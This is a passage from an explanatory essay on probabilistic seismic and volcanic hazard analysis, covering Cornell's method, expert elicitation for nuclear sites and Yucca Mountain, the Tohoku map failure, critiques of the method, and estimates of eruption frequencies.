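1. List the sources of earthquakes that could affect the site. A source may be a known fault or, where nobody can match past earthquakes to faults, a whole area in which they are equally likely anywhere.
2. Estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude.
3. Use a ground-motion model to estimate the chance that an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance would shake the site harder than the chosen level.
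4. Multiply the rate of each kind of earthquake by that chance, and add up the results for all magnitudes, distances and sources.

Reactor engineers use the same rule when they multiply the frequency of a pipe break by the chance that the cooling then fails. Repeating the calculation for different levels of shaking gives a curve that engineers can use to compare designs. For a site in Turkey, Cornell calculated that raising the design intensity by about 0.7 of a step on the twelve-step Mercalli scale would halve the risk.

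Cornell's formula gave a single strength of shaking for each magnitude and distance. But two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can shake a site very differently, so modern ground-motion models give a median and a spread around it. The spread usually follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale.

For the second step, analysts usually rely on the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM

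where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually about 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Suppose a region has an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once in 10 years. It should then have one of magnitude 6 or more once in 100 years, and one of magnitude 7 or more once in 1,000 years.

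Cornell assumed that earthquakes happen independently at a constant rate, as Raju later did for reactor accidents. If a region averages one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 1,000 years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is then 1 − e^(−50/1000), or 4.9%. The chance of none in 200 years is 82%, so 200 years of records would probably contain no such earthquake.

### The largest earthquake a region can have

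The Gutenberg–Richter law can't hold for earthquakes of unlimited size. An earthquake one unit of magnitude larger releases about 32 times as much energy but is only ten times rarer, so each magnitude class would release about three times as much total energy as the class below it, without limit. An analyst can avoid this by setting a maximum magnitude or by making the rate fall more steeply above a "corner" magnitude (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017, *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*). In a worldwide catalogue for 1977 to 2000, the number of earthquakes follows the law up to about magnitude 7.7 and then drops below it.

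A single region rarely has enough large earthquakes to show how large they can get there. Cornell warned in 1968 that there were too few data on the largest magnitudes to confirm any assumption about them, and that the choice of assumption might affect estimates of very rare shaking.

The example region shows how much it can matter. The rates below come from the law, but the chances of shaking at the site are invented.

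| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance of strong shaking | Chance of extreme shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 1% | 0 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.009 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 7 to 8 | 0.0009 | 50% | 1% |
| 8 to 9 | 0.00009 | 90% | 20% |

Multiplying across each row and adding up the rows gives these results:

| Largest possible magnitude | Strong shaking | Extreme shaking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Once in 560 years | Once in 1.1 million years |
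| 8 | Once in 440 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 9 | Once in 430 years | Once in 36,000 years |

Raising the assumed maximum magnitude from 7 to 9 increases the estimated frequency of strong shaking by 30% and makes the estimate for extreme shaking 31 times higher. The choice of maximum therefore matters when designing a nuclear plant, though it makes almost no difference for an ordinary building.

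### Logic trees and the range of expert opinion

An analyst who doesn't know the maximum magnitude can put several values into a logic tree, a set of alternative models weighted by how credible experts judge them to be. Suppose the experts give weights of 60%, 30% and 10% to maximum magnitudes of 7, 8 and 9. The weighted mean rate of extreme shaking is then about once in 160,000 years. The median rate is once in 1.1 million years, because the magnitude 7 branch gives that figure and has most of the weight. The magnitude 9 branch contributes nearly half of the mean rate, although the experts thought it had only a 10% chance of being right.

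Real trees also have branches for many other choices, such as where the faults lie and which ground-motion model to use. One official Italian model had 16 branches, and its successor some 15 years later has about 600, according to *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*.

In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), an American group, published guidelines for using experts to choose the weights, with four levels of effort. At Level 4, the most elaborate, panels of specialists hear the case for rival models at a series of workshops. Each specialist then impartially assesses all the models, including any of their own, and a facilitator combines the assessments. The specialists don't have to agree, because the aim is to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists hold. Unlike Cooke's method, the procedure doesn't weight experts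 by their scores on seed questions, so it has no direct check on whether their ranges are too narrow.

Switzerland used Level 4 for its four nuclear plant sites in the PEGASOS study, which the plants' operators carried out from 2001 to 2004 because the regulator required it. *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* (Renault, 2014) describes measuring both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty as the key part of the work. The uncertainty was large. In its summary, *PEGASOS*, the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI says it thought well of the project overall and used it to make the plants safer, but suggested refinements that might reduce the "substantial spread" of the results.

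The operators then paid for a second study with new data and better models. It ran from 2008 to 2013 and involved 25 key experts from nine countries, according to swissnuclear (2024), the operators' association. Afterwards ENSI adopted its own hybrid hazard model and told the operators to prove, in three stages by the end of 2020, that their plants could withstand an extremely unlikely earthquake.

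A wide spread is expensive for operators because the unlikely branches raise the mean. New measurements are a good reason to narrow it, but experts can also narrow it by coming to agree with one another, which would make the plants look safer without any new evidence. Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at one of the plants, writes in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016) that the scientists in both Swiss studies worked completely independently of the sponsors. He had earlier published a critique of how PEGASOS applied the SSHAC procedure, and Cornell was among those who answered it.

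### Shaking once in 100 million years

The first study to use SSHAC's Level 4 was for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste. Several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts worked on it for three years and finished in 1998. Their results mostly concerned shaking with an annual probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the regulations required the repository's designers to consider probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million a year (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004, *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*). That is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance over the repository's nominal life of 10,000 years.

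*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports the values below, which analysts got by extending the 1998 curve that far. One g is the acceleration of a falling object.

| Annual probability | Peak acceleration | Peak speed of the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 metres per second |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 metres per second |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 metres per second |

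No recorded earthquake had shaken the ground as hard as the largest of these values, and most qualified seismologists thought shaking that strong was physically impossible.

An estimate for once in 100 million years is the product of two less extreme numbers, so it can make sense even though the mountain's rock is only about 13 million years old. The main faults nearby produce an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7 about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. Shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 100 million is therefore roughly what one in every 1,000 to 2,000 of those earthquakes would cause.

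The difficulty is that the tail of the ground-motion model has no upper limit. Suppose one earthquake in six shakes the site at least twice as hard as the median. On the usual bell-shaped curve, one in 20 would then exceed three times the median, and one in 2,000 nearly ten times. An analyst who asks for a smaller probability always gets stronger shaking, even if the rock would break first. Disagreement among the experts made this worse. Some gave higher medians or wider spreads than others, and the estimates with the widest spreads have the most influence on the result at very low probabilities.

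In 2003 the Department of Energy formed a committee to find out whether such shaking was plausible, and it later funded a five-year research programme at $1 million a year. Thomas Hanks of the US Geological Survey chaired the committee, and Cornell served on it until his death in 2007.

### Rocks that should have fallen

A precariously balanced rock shows that the ground under it has not shaken hard enough to topple it since it became precarious. James Brune and his colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, found about 100 such rocks on the mountain's west face. Researchers modelled nine of these rocks and stacks of rocks in three dimensions and simulated how they would respond to earthquakes. To estimate how long some of them had been precarious, researchers measured chlorine-36, which cosmic rays produce in exposed rock.

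A rock called Nichole has probably been precarious for at least 180,000 years. The committee calculated that it would have to lower the 1998 curve by a factor of 35 to 39 to give Nichole even a 5% chance of surviving that long. For Tripod, a stack about 1.5 metres tall that has stood for 60,000 to 75,000 years, the factor was 22 to 27. A 5% chance of survival corresponds to about three expected topplings, so the 1998 curve implies more than 100 expected topplings for Nichole.

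Old precarious rocks count against the curve even though researchers can find only those still standing, because at the rate the curve implies, none would have survived. Their ages are a more serious weakness in this evidence. A coating on the rocks gives a minimum age of 15,000 years, and if they became precarious only 15,000 years ago, they are no longer clear evidence against the study.

The rock around the planned tunnels provided a much longer record. It is full of cavities left by gas as volcanic ash cooled 12.8 million years ago, and none shows damage from shaking. Engineers crushed large samples in a laboratory to measure how much strain causes visible damage. They estimated that the ground would have to move at 1 to 2.3 metres per second to cause such damage if the rock was relatively weak, or 1.7 to 4.8 if it was stronger. To give the cavities a 5% chance of surviving undamaged,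 the committee had to lower the 1998 curve by a factor of 18 for the weaker rock and 2.7 for the stronger.

Even this record is too short to test the most extreme figure, 1 in 100 million a year. If shaking of a given strength has not occurred in 12.8 million years, the 95% upper limit on its annual rate is about 1 in 4 million, which is 23 times higher.

The committee needed physical models to estimate the most extreme shaking. Joe Andrews, a seismologist, simulated an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the large fault beside the mountain. The earthquake would shift the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice the largest slip known from any earthquake of that type. Yet the ground at the depth of the repository would move sideways at only 4.3 metres per second, or 3.6 if the simulation allowed the rock to yield. More extreme assumptions could raise these speeds by about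 a third, still far below 13 metres per second. Other scientists simulated simplified versions of the earthquake with their own programs and got similar results.

Hanks and his colleagues concluded that the 1998 study had significantly overstated the hazard, both at the extremes and at probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. They judged it too high in that range mainly because newer ground-motion models gave lower medians. They did not recommend cutting off the curve at two or three standard deviations, because they knew of no analysis that would justify it.

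The extended curve gave a probability for shaking that nobody had seen. Researchers could still find evidence against it because earthquakes had left traces over millions of years and because the strength of rock limits how hard the ground can shake.

### The earthquake that Japan's map left out

The estimate for Yucca Mountain was too high, but Japan's was much too low. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake broke the fault off the Tohoku coast in north-eastern Japan. Its tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high, killed more than 19,000 people and disabled the Fukushima reactors.

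Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) report in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that the official forecast had given a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in part of that area within 30 years. The earthquake that occurred released about 150 times as much energy. The forecasters had divided the offshore trench into segments, expected earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 on them, and assumed that different segments would not break together, but five did. The 2010 national map gave less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking that occurred within two years.

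The forecasters had a scientific reason for leaving out magnitude 9 earthquakes. In 1980 two seismologists compared the largest known earthquakes at different trenches, where one plate of the earth's crust slides beneath another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to happen only where the sinking plate was young and moving fast, and the plate off Tohoku didn't meet both conditions. A plausible explanation was that young, fast plates press harder against the plate above.

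But the pattern came from a short record. Earthquakes of magnitude 9 happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. Most trenches had not had one in that time. In 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the theory put the maximum at about 8, and by 2007 researchers with better data found that the pattern had disappeared.

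Geologists had also published evidence of a huge tsunami that hit the Tohoku coast in 869, and some villages had old stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height. Satellite measurements showed strain building up faster than the accepted theory implied. The official map did not yet take all this into account.

The forecasters put too low a maximum magnitude into Cornell's sum because they treated the largest earthquake on record as the largest possible. The sum itself was not at fault. An analyst using a logic tree could have given magnitude 9 a small weight, but a tree includes only the branches that somebody thinks to be worth adding, and most Japanese seismologists thought such an earthquake would not happen there.

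### Whether to abandon the method

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued soon after the earthquake that Japan should discard the map and the methods behind it. He pointed out that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck where the map showed relatively low probabilities. Stein and colleagues, including Geller, made the milder proposal that mapmakers state their uncertainties clearly and test each map against simple alternatives, such as one that gives a whole region the same hazard.

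The seismologists Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied to the critics in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, arguing that they had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake. The number of fatal earthquakes also depends on buildings, population and tsunamis, which a shaking map does not cover.

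Such a count can also mislead simply because the area marked dangerous is small. If a map correctly marks a tenth of a country as having five times as many earthquakes per square kilometre as the rest, nearly two-thirds of the earthquakes will still happen outside that tenth.

This is a better reply to Geller's count than to the case of Tohoku. The probability the map gave for shaking there was far too low. One unlikely event is weak evidence against the map, since some unlikely events are bound to happen somewhere on a map that large. The stronger evidence is that the low probability depended on a theory that other earthquakes had already contradicted.

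Mulargia and colleagues went further in 2017 and called for engineers and governments to abandon PSHA altogether. They argue that:

- **Its assumptions are false.** Earthquakes come in clusters, so they are not independent. The idea that a fault repeats much the same "characteristic" earthquake, which many hazard studies also use, has failed when researchers tested it worldwide.
- **It treats frequencies as probabilities.** The rate of past earthquakes tells us the probability of future ones only if a random process produces them, and nobody has shown that one does.
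- **It has failed in practice.** Destructive earthquakes keep striking areas that the maps rated as low risk.

They also reject using logic trees to combine uncertainties that come from a lack of knowledge. They argue that applying Newton's law of gravitation doesn't require a panel of experts, and that needing one here shows the exercise is unscientific.

Clustering affects some estimates more than others. Suppose the magnitude 7 earthquakes in the earlier example always came in pairs, one soon after the other, with a pair every 2,000 years on average. The average rate of earthquakes would be the same, but the chance of at least one in 50 years would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. Just after the first of a pair, another within 50 years would be almost certain. Cornell knew that his assumption ignored aftershocks, but he considered it adequate for rare, major earthquakes and thought that many regions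 would never have enough data to support anything more complicated.

The objection about frequencies is right if a probability has to be a property of the earth. On the subjective view, a person can give a probability even to the outcome of a process that isn't random. But a defender who takes this view can't also present the result as an objective measurement, and Mulargia and colleagues complain that people treat it as one. Cornell wanted to separate the seismologist's work from the engineer's so that each made the right decisions. Mulargia and colleagues think this separation lets everyone avoid responsibility, because engineers and owners can point to the number if a building falls down.

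They would rather have owners, engineers and officials openly accept that the risk is uncertain and start by strengthening weak buildings. That is sensible for a city full of old houses, but the designer of a new nuclear plant still has to choose how much shaking it should withstand, and any choice implies a view of how likely stronger shaking is.

### Comparing the maps with old records

Both sides said they wanted to know how well the maps perform, but a map that gives the shaking expected once in 475 years takes centuries to test. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) instead generated artificial earthquake histories from the same assumptions as a map. On average the shaking matched the map, but individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused much stronger shaking than the map showed.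 So the arithmetic of PSHA works, and one earthquake with stronger shaking than mapped does not prove a map wrong, but this method can't test whether the assumptions are true.

Researchers use old descriptions of damage to estimate how strongly each place shook. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compared seismic hazard maps of five countries or regions with such records. If a map shows the level of shaking expected once in T years, the share of places where shaking exceeds that level in t years should be 1 − e^(−t/T).

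| Region | Years of records | Map | Expected share of places | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | Once in 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | Once in 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | Once in 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | Once in 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | Once in 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

These comparisons suggested that the maps overestimated shaking in all five cases, whereas critics after the Tohoku earthquake had worried that the maps underestimated it. A single earthquake can shake hundreds of places at once, so the result for any one region could be luck. Luck is a much weaker explanation for five errors in the same direction, especially since different groups made the maps and compiled the records.

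Salditch and colleagues looked for a shared cause. Allowing for local soils made the mismatch in California slightly worse. Leaving out small earthquakes, which the old records often miss, reduced it by 10% to 15%, and using the median of the logic tree instead of the mean reduced it by about 10%.

The largest cause of the mismatch was the way the maps were compared with the old records. The maps give acceleration or speed, while the records give intensity, a scale based on what people saw and felt. The standard equations for converting the maps' values to intensity work well for typical shaking but overestimate intensity for unusually strong shaking, which contributes most to the maps. Correcting this error reduced the mismatch in California by 40% to 70%.

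Seth Stein, who led the 2012 critique, was a co-author. He said that the team had begun ten years earlier expecting to find serious problems, but that "it looks like there's no fundamental problem" with the maps, according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024). The correction doesn't remove the whole mismatch, however. If it applies in full to the 475-year map of California, shaking would have exceeded the map in about 15% to 22% of places, compared with the expected 29%. The team has not yet made the same correction for the other countries. The California test also used the 2018 national model, which the US Geological Survey has since replaced with a 2023 version.

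Historical records can be used to test maps of the shaking expected once in a few hundred years, or perhaps a couple of thousand. Nuclear plants need estimates for much rarer shaking, which have to be tested against geological evidence. *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record* describes a study in Austria that used layers of lake mud disturbed by earthquakes over 14,000 years to build a hazard curve and compare it with the calculated one. If a lake record of that length shows no shaking above some level, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such shaking is about once in 4,700 years. A precarious rock like Nichole can lower the limit to about once in 60,000 years, but only for shaking strong enough to topple it and only where it stands.

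## Eruption probabilities at Yucca Mountain, on Montserrat and for the largest volcanoes

Yucca Mountain faced a hazard from volcanoes as well as earthquakes. Small volcanoes had erupted within 50 kilometres of it in three episodes over roughly the past two million years, and magma from a new one could cut through the waste tunnels. The US Department of Energy paid for a study of how likely this was, and Coppersmith and Perman (1996) reported the results in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*.

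The study used ten experts, some from the Yucca Mountain project and some from outside it. They attended workshops and field trips, practised expressing their uncertainty as probabilities, and then each supplied the judgments for a separate model. They had to estimate the yearly chance, over the next 10,000 years, that magma would enter the repository, whether or not it reached the surface. They did not have to estimate how much radioactivity would escape.

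### Ten models from one short record

Magma often rises through a crack and hardens into a dike, an upright sheet of rock that can be several kilometres long. A volcano can therefore damage the repository without erupting directly above it. The simplest calculation multiplies the rate of volcanic events by the share of the region in which an event would hit the repository:

annual frequency = (N / T) × (a / A)

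Here N is the number of events in the region over the past T years, A is the region's area, and a is the area of the repository, enlarged to allow for the length of the dikes. Suppose there were six events in two million years in a region of 1,000 square kilometres, and the enlarged repository area is five square kilometres. The probability of an event disrupting the repository is then 1.5 × 10^-8 a year, or about once in 67 million years.

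The experts' models let the rate vary from place to place. For each square kilometre, the analysts multiplied the rate of events by the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository, and then added up the results. The experts used four kinds of spatial model:

- A new volcano is equally likely anywhere in the region.
- The region has several zones, each with its own rate.
- The rate follows a bell-shaped curve centred on a cluster of past volcanoes, such as the one in Crater Flat, the basin beside the mountain.
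- Each past event raises the rate in the area around it.

Models with zones gave the lowest results because they usually confined the highest rate to a Crater Flat zone that excluded the repository. But the mean results of the four kinds of model were within a factor of two of one another.

The experts also had to choose how far back to count eruptions. A record of ten million years contains more eruptions than a record of one million, but the older ones may reflect conditions that have since changed. Seven of the ten experts assumed a constant rate over the period they chose, and the other three also gave some weight to a changing rate. Coppersmith and Perman report that one of those three, Bruce Crowe, thought a constant rate was probably the best description because eruptions result from many interacting processes.

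Weighting all ten experts equally gave a combined mean of 1.5 × 10^-8 a year, or about 1 in 67 million. Coppersmith and Perman give a 90% range from about 1 in 1.9 billion to 1 in 20 million. Wendell Duffield had the lowest individual mean, 1 in 625 million. He relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay in Crater Flat. George Thompson had the highest mean, 1 in 30 million.

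### Just above the threshold

The combined mean was only one and a half times the regulatory threshold of 1 in 100 million a year, below which the repository's designers could have argued for leaving volcanoes out of their safety assessment. Because the figure was above the threshold, they had to include volcanoes and work out what magma would do to the waste.

Six of the ten experts had means above the threshold. Without the two experts with the highest means, the combined mean would still have been just above the threshold, but without the top three it would have been below. When the analysts treated each volcanic event as a point instead of a dike, the combined mean fell to 5.7 × 10^-9, well under the threshold. These choices mattered because the rule had a sharp cutoff, even though the top of the 90% range was about 90 times the bottom.

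To test whether a different panel would have reached a different answer, the analysts simulated 1,000 new panels, each made by drawing ten experts at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The results varied little, and the analysts concluded that repeating the whole study would probably not change the answer much. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one or two people. However, the simulated panels all used the same geological record, so the test couldn't reveal an error in it. About two-thirds of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the largest part of that came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions.

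The experts knew they might have missed volcanoes buried by sediment. Thompson allowed for as many hidden events as visible ones, and George Walker for up to four times as many. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability*, an aerial magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested that there might be more buried volcanoes in the area. Geologists drilled into some of the suspected volcanoes to identify them. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues describe the effort to revise the study in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*.

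In the simple formula, the frequency is proportional to N, so a discovery that doubled the number of past events nearby would double the frequency to 3 × 10^-8. That would not change the regulatory conclusion, because the frequency was already above the threshold.

The rock chosen for the tunnels provides a rough upper limit, as it did for shaking. It is 13 million years old, and nobody has found a dike in it. If the search would have found any dike that was there, the limit is again about 1 in 4 million a year, 15 times the experts' mean. Some researchers had argued for a rate as high as 1 in a million a year, but at that rate the rock should contain about 13 dikes.

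In 2005 William Hinze, a geophysicist on a panel that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said that most scientifically acceptable estimates lay between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million a year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca* (2005). The panel also complained that scientists knew too little about what magma would do to the repository. A Yucca Mountain Project fact sheet for the public put the chance of no disruption at 99.9999984% each year, which means about a 1 in 6,300 chance of disruption over 10,000 years.

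### Elicitation during an eruption

Caribbean volcanologists had a more urgent reason to want a formal method. In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe became restless, and scientists argued in public about whether it would erupt. The authorities were anxious to avoid a repeat of 1902, when an eruption on nearby Martinique killed about 29,000 people, so they evacuated more than 70,000 people for three months. The evacuation cost several hundred million dollars, and no major eruption came. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that the quarrel badly damaged volcanologists' credibility. In 1994 he and Gordon Woo suggested using Cooke's classical model in the next crisis.

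The next crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat erupted after about 400 quiet years. The island had about 12,000 people, and the volcano took up a third of it. The main danger was pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill nearly everyone in their path. They formed when parts of the growing lava dome collapsed.

Scientists at Montserrat's observatory first used the classical model in August and September 1995. In June 1997 a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone, and that December a panel began regularly assessing the risk to the population. By 2006, Cooke and Goossens had records of 29,079 expert judgments on volcanoes and dams, more than for any other subject in their database.

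The scientists wrote the seed questions in a hurry. One was about the percentage of volcano deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall says they were meant to test judgment about hazards, not scholarship. That is a reasonable aim in an emergency, but these questions resembled the volcano forecasts much less than the Dutch water-level questions resembled the Dutch forecasts.

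More than 70 scientists and technicians answered the seed questions. With the standard scoring, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall showed that treating the answers as if there had been only a third as many questions reduced this ratio to 27. The calculation is the same as Calleo's correction for dependent questions, but its purpose was to make the weights easier for the people involved to accept, so the weights depended only partly on the experts' performance.

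### From a probability to an evacuation

The panel usually met every six months and estimated probabilities for the next 6 or 12 months. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives an example in which the experts estimated the probability that the next significant development within a year would be new lava. Their combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

In 2002 the dome was growing in a way that threatened houses in the lower Belham Valley, north-west of the volcano. Sparks and Aspinall, who both worked on the assessment, describe it in *Volcanic Activity*. It went roughly like this:

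1. From past flows and computer models, the panel concluded that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower valley, and that one of 10 million would reach the sea.
2. The experts estimated the chance of such a collapse in that direction within six months. They considered which way the lava was growing, whether heavy rain might trigger a collapse, and whether the eruption might stop or the dome might fall another way first.
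3. The analysts combined these probabilities with the number of people in the valley and the share of people in a flow's path who die, about 90% in past eruptions.
4. A Monte Carlo calculation then gave the chance of various numbers of deaths, with and without an evacuation.

Evacuating the valley would reduce the risk to the population by a factor of ten, to less than the risk from hurricanes. The authorities cleared the area on scientific advice in October 2002. In July 2003 a huge collapse went east instead, which removed the threat, and people returned in August.

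The feared collapse never reached the valley, and the eruption feared on Guadeloupe never came. That doesn't make either evacuation a mistake. If a deadly flow had a 5% chance of reaching occupied houses, moving people out could be right even though 19 times out of 20 no flow would reach them. The advantage on Montserrat was that the panel had stated its probability in advance and could explain how it had arrived at the figure.

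The authorities also asked how long the eruption would last. As a reference class, the scientists used 137 eruptions that had built lava domes. About 85% had ended within five years, but those that lasted longer tended to last much longer. The Soufrière Hills eruption had already gone on for 94 months, so the scientists gave it a 3% chance of ending in the next six months and a 50% chance of lasting 20 years or more. Only 15 of the 137 eruptions had lasted more than five years, so the long-range figures depended on very few cases. The last lava emerged in February 2010, less than 15 years after the eruption began, but in 2012 scientists were still calling this a pause.

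### How the Montserrat forecasts fared

The panel made enough short-term forecasts to score them. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, report a comparison of 110 forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast / squared error of a baseline)

which is positive if the forecast was closer to the outcome than an uninformed baseline was. According to Aspinall's slides, 84 of the 110 forecasts had positive scores, as did 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. (Both sources give the second share as 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.) No hazard took the scientists by surprise, and the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the time of the review.

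This is a better record than most forecasters of rare disasters can offer, but the test is easy. If the baseline gives every event a 50% chance, forecasts of 45% and 1% both get positive scores when the event doesn't happen. Someone who gives low probabilities to a list of unusual disasters will nearly always beat such a baseline. Counting positive scores also doesn't show whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Against this baseline, even an accurate forecaster would score negatively on about 30% of those events.

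The forecasts were not independent either, since they all concerned one volcano and the same experts often made them. Aspinall and Wadge had also helped to produce the assessments they were reviewing. They acknowledge, however, that few if any decisions about zone boundaries can be traced to the panel's specific advice, although most were consistent with it. The observatory gave day-to-day guidance, and the authorities didn't formally tell the panel why they had moved a boundary.

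Montserrat also had no equivalent of the American safety goals for reactors. The panel could tell people that their chance of dying was, say, 1 in 1,000 a year, but nobody had decided what level of risk was tolerable. Officials compared the figures with everyday risks and the island's other natural hazards.

### Eruptions that nobody has recorded in writing

The panel on Montserrat could revise its estimates every few months. At the other extreme are the largest explosive eruptions, which have no written record at all. Volcanologists measure their size by the mass of material thrown out:

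M = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7

An eruption of magnitude 8 ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material, and each step up the scale means ten times as much. The largest known eruption of the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia about 73,000 years ago, had a magnitude of 9.1.

In *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004) compiled the known eruptions of magnitude 8 or more. They found 42 in the past 36 million years and estimated that such eruptions happen once every 45,000 to 714,000 years. They concluded that over periods shorter than 100,000 years, explosive eruptions are considerably more frequent than asteroid impacts of similar energy.

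*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) gives a much shorter average interval between eruptions, with a best estimate of 17,000 years and a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The table shows the chance of at least one such eruption in a century under each estimate.

| Estimate | Average interval | Chance in a century |
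|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues, shortest interval | 45,000 years | 0.22% |
| Mason and colleagues, longest interval | 714,000 years | 0.014% |
| Rougier and colleagues, best estimate | 17,000 years | 0.59% |
| Rougier and colleagues, 95% range | 5,200 to 48,000 years | 1.9% to 0.21% |

Written history is too short to show which estimate is right. If these eruptions happen once every 17,000 years on average, there is a 75% chance of none in the past 5,000 years.

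### Correcting for lost eruptions

Erosion removes traces of old eruptions and later deposits bury them, so dividing the number of known eruptions by the time underestimates the rate. Rougier and colleagues began with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years and plotted the running total for each size range against time. The total should grow steadily if the true rate was constant and the record complete, but for most sizes it grew faster towards the present, which they took as a sign that many older eruptions were missing.

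For each eruption size, they therefore picked by eye the date after which the record seemed complete, and ignored everything earlier. Suppose geologists know of 20 eruptions of some size in the past 10,000 years, and 10 of them happened in the last 1,000. The whole record gives one eruption every 500 years, but the recent part, if it is complete, gives one every 100. Discarding the 10 older eruptions widens the statistical uncertainty but removes a large bias.

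This did not work for the largest eruptions, because there were too few in the recent record. For those of magnitude 7.5 or more, the team kept the full 100,000-year record. It treated the number of known eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 as a minimum, and allowed for one or two eruptions in the class below that might have been larger than recorded. It then fitted a smooth curve to all the sizes together, so that the better-recorded smaller eruptions helped determine the rate of the largest.

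The known record contains four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years, but the curve implies an average of about 12. Rougier and colleagues think that geologists have yet to find around eight, or fewer if some eruptions have been assigned to the wrong magnitude class. If the average were 12 and the record were complete, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be less than 1%, so either eruptions are missing from the record or the curve is wrong.

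Earlier work gives some reason to doubt the curve. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, found that extending a model of smaller eruptions beyond magnitude 8 implied a maximum size much smaller than eruptions in the geological record. They suggested that eruptions above magnitude 7 work by a different mechanism. Rougier and colleagues, who include Sparks, accept that their use of smaller eruptions would not be appropriate if magnitude 8 eruptions had a different mechanism. Their main argument for a smooth curve is that adding together many different volcanoes should even out the peculiarities of each.

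For magnitude 7 eruptions, however, the new estimate of the return period was longer, at 1,200 years compared with around 400 in three earlier estimates. Rougier and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from rounding. Volcanologists often report magnitudes as whole numbers, so an eruption of magnitude 6.7 may enter the database as 7. An analyst who counts everything from 7 upwards then includes it by mistake. The team reduced this error by using classes centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5.

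### What the earlier range left out

The new best estimate of 17,000 years lies outside the range that Mason and colleagues gave, even though the longest interval in that range was 16 times the shortest. The two ranges overlap only between 45,000 and 48,000 years. As Rougier and colleagues acknowledge, Mason and colleagues recognised that their record was incomplete and that the rate might have changed over 36 million years. But nobody had a good estimate of how many eruptions were missing from the record.

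The range from 5,200 to 48,000 years has a similar limitation. It accounts for the small number of recorded eruptions and for some missing ones, but it depends on the assumption that one smooth curve covers all sizes. If Deligne and colleagues are right about a different mechanism, the true interval could lie outside this range.

An earlier study had used the range from Mason and colleagues to argue that a worldwide volcano monitoring system would be worth at least ten times its cost. The shorter interval from Rougier and colleagues strengthens that case. They also question whether a country should pay to reduce a smaller disaster's probability below 1 in 17,000 a year when a much worse eruption is that likely anyway. This argument is weaker because nobody can yet prevent a giant eruption, so a country may still get more for its money by making a dam or a reactor safer.

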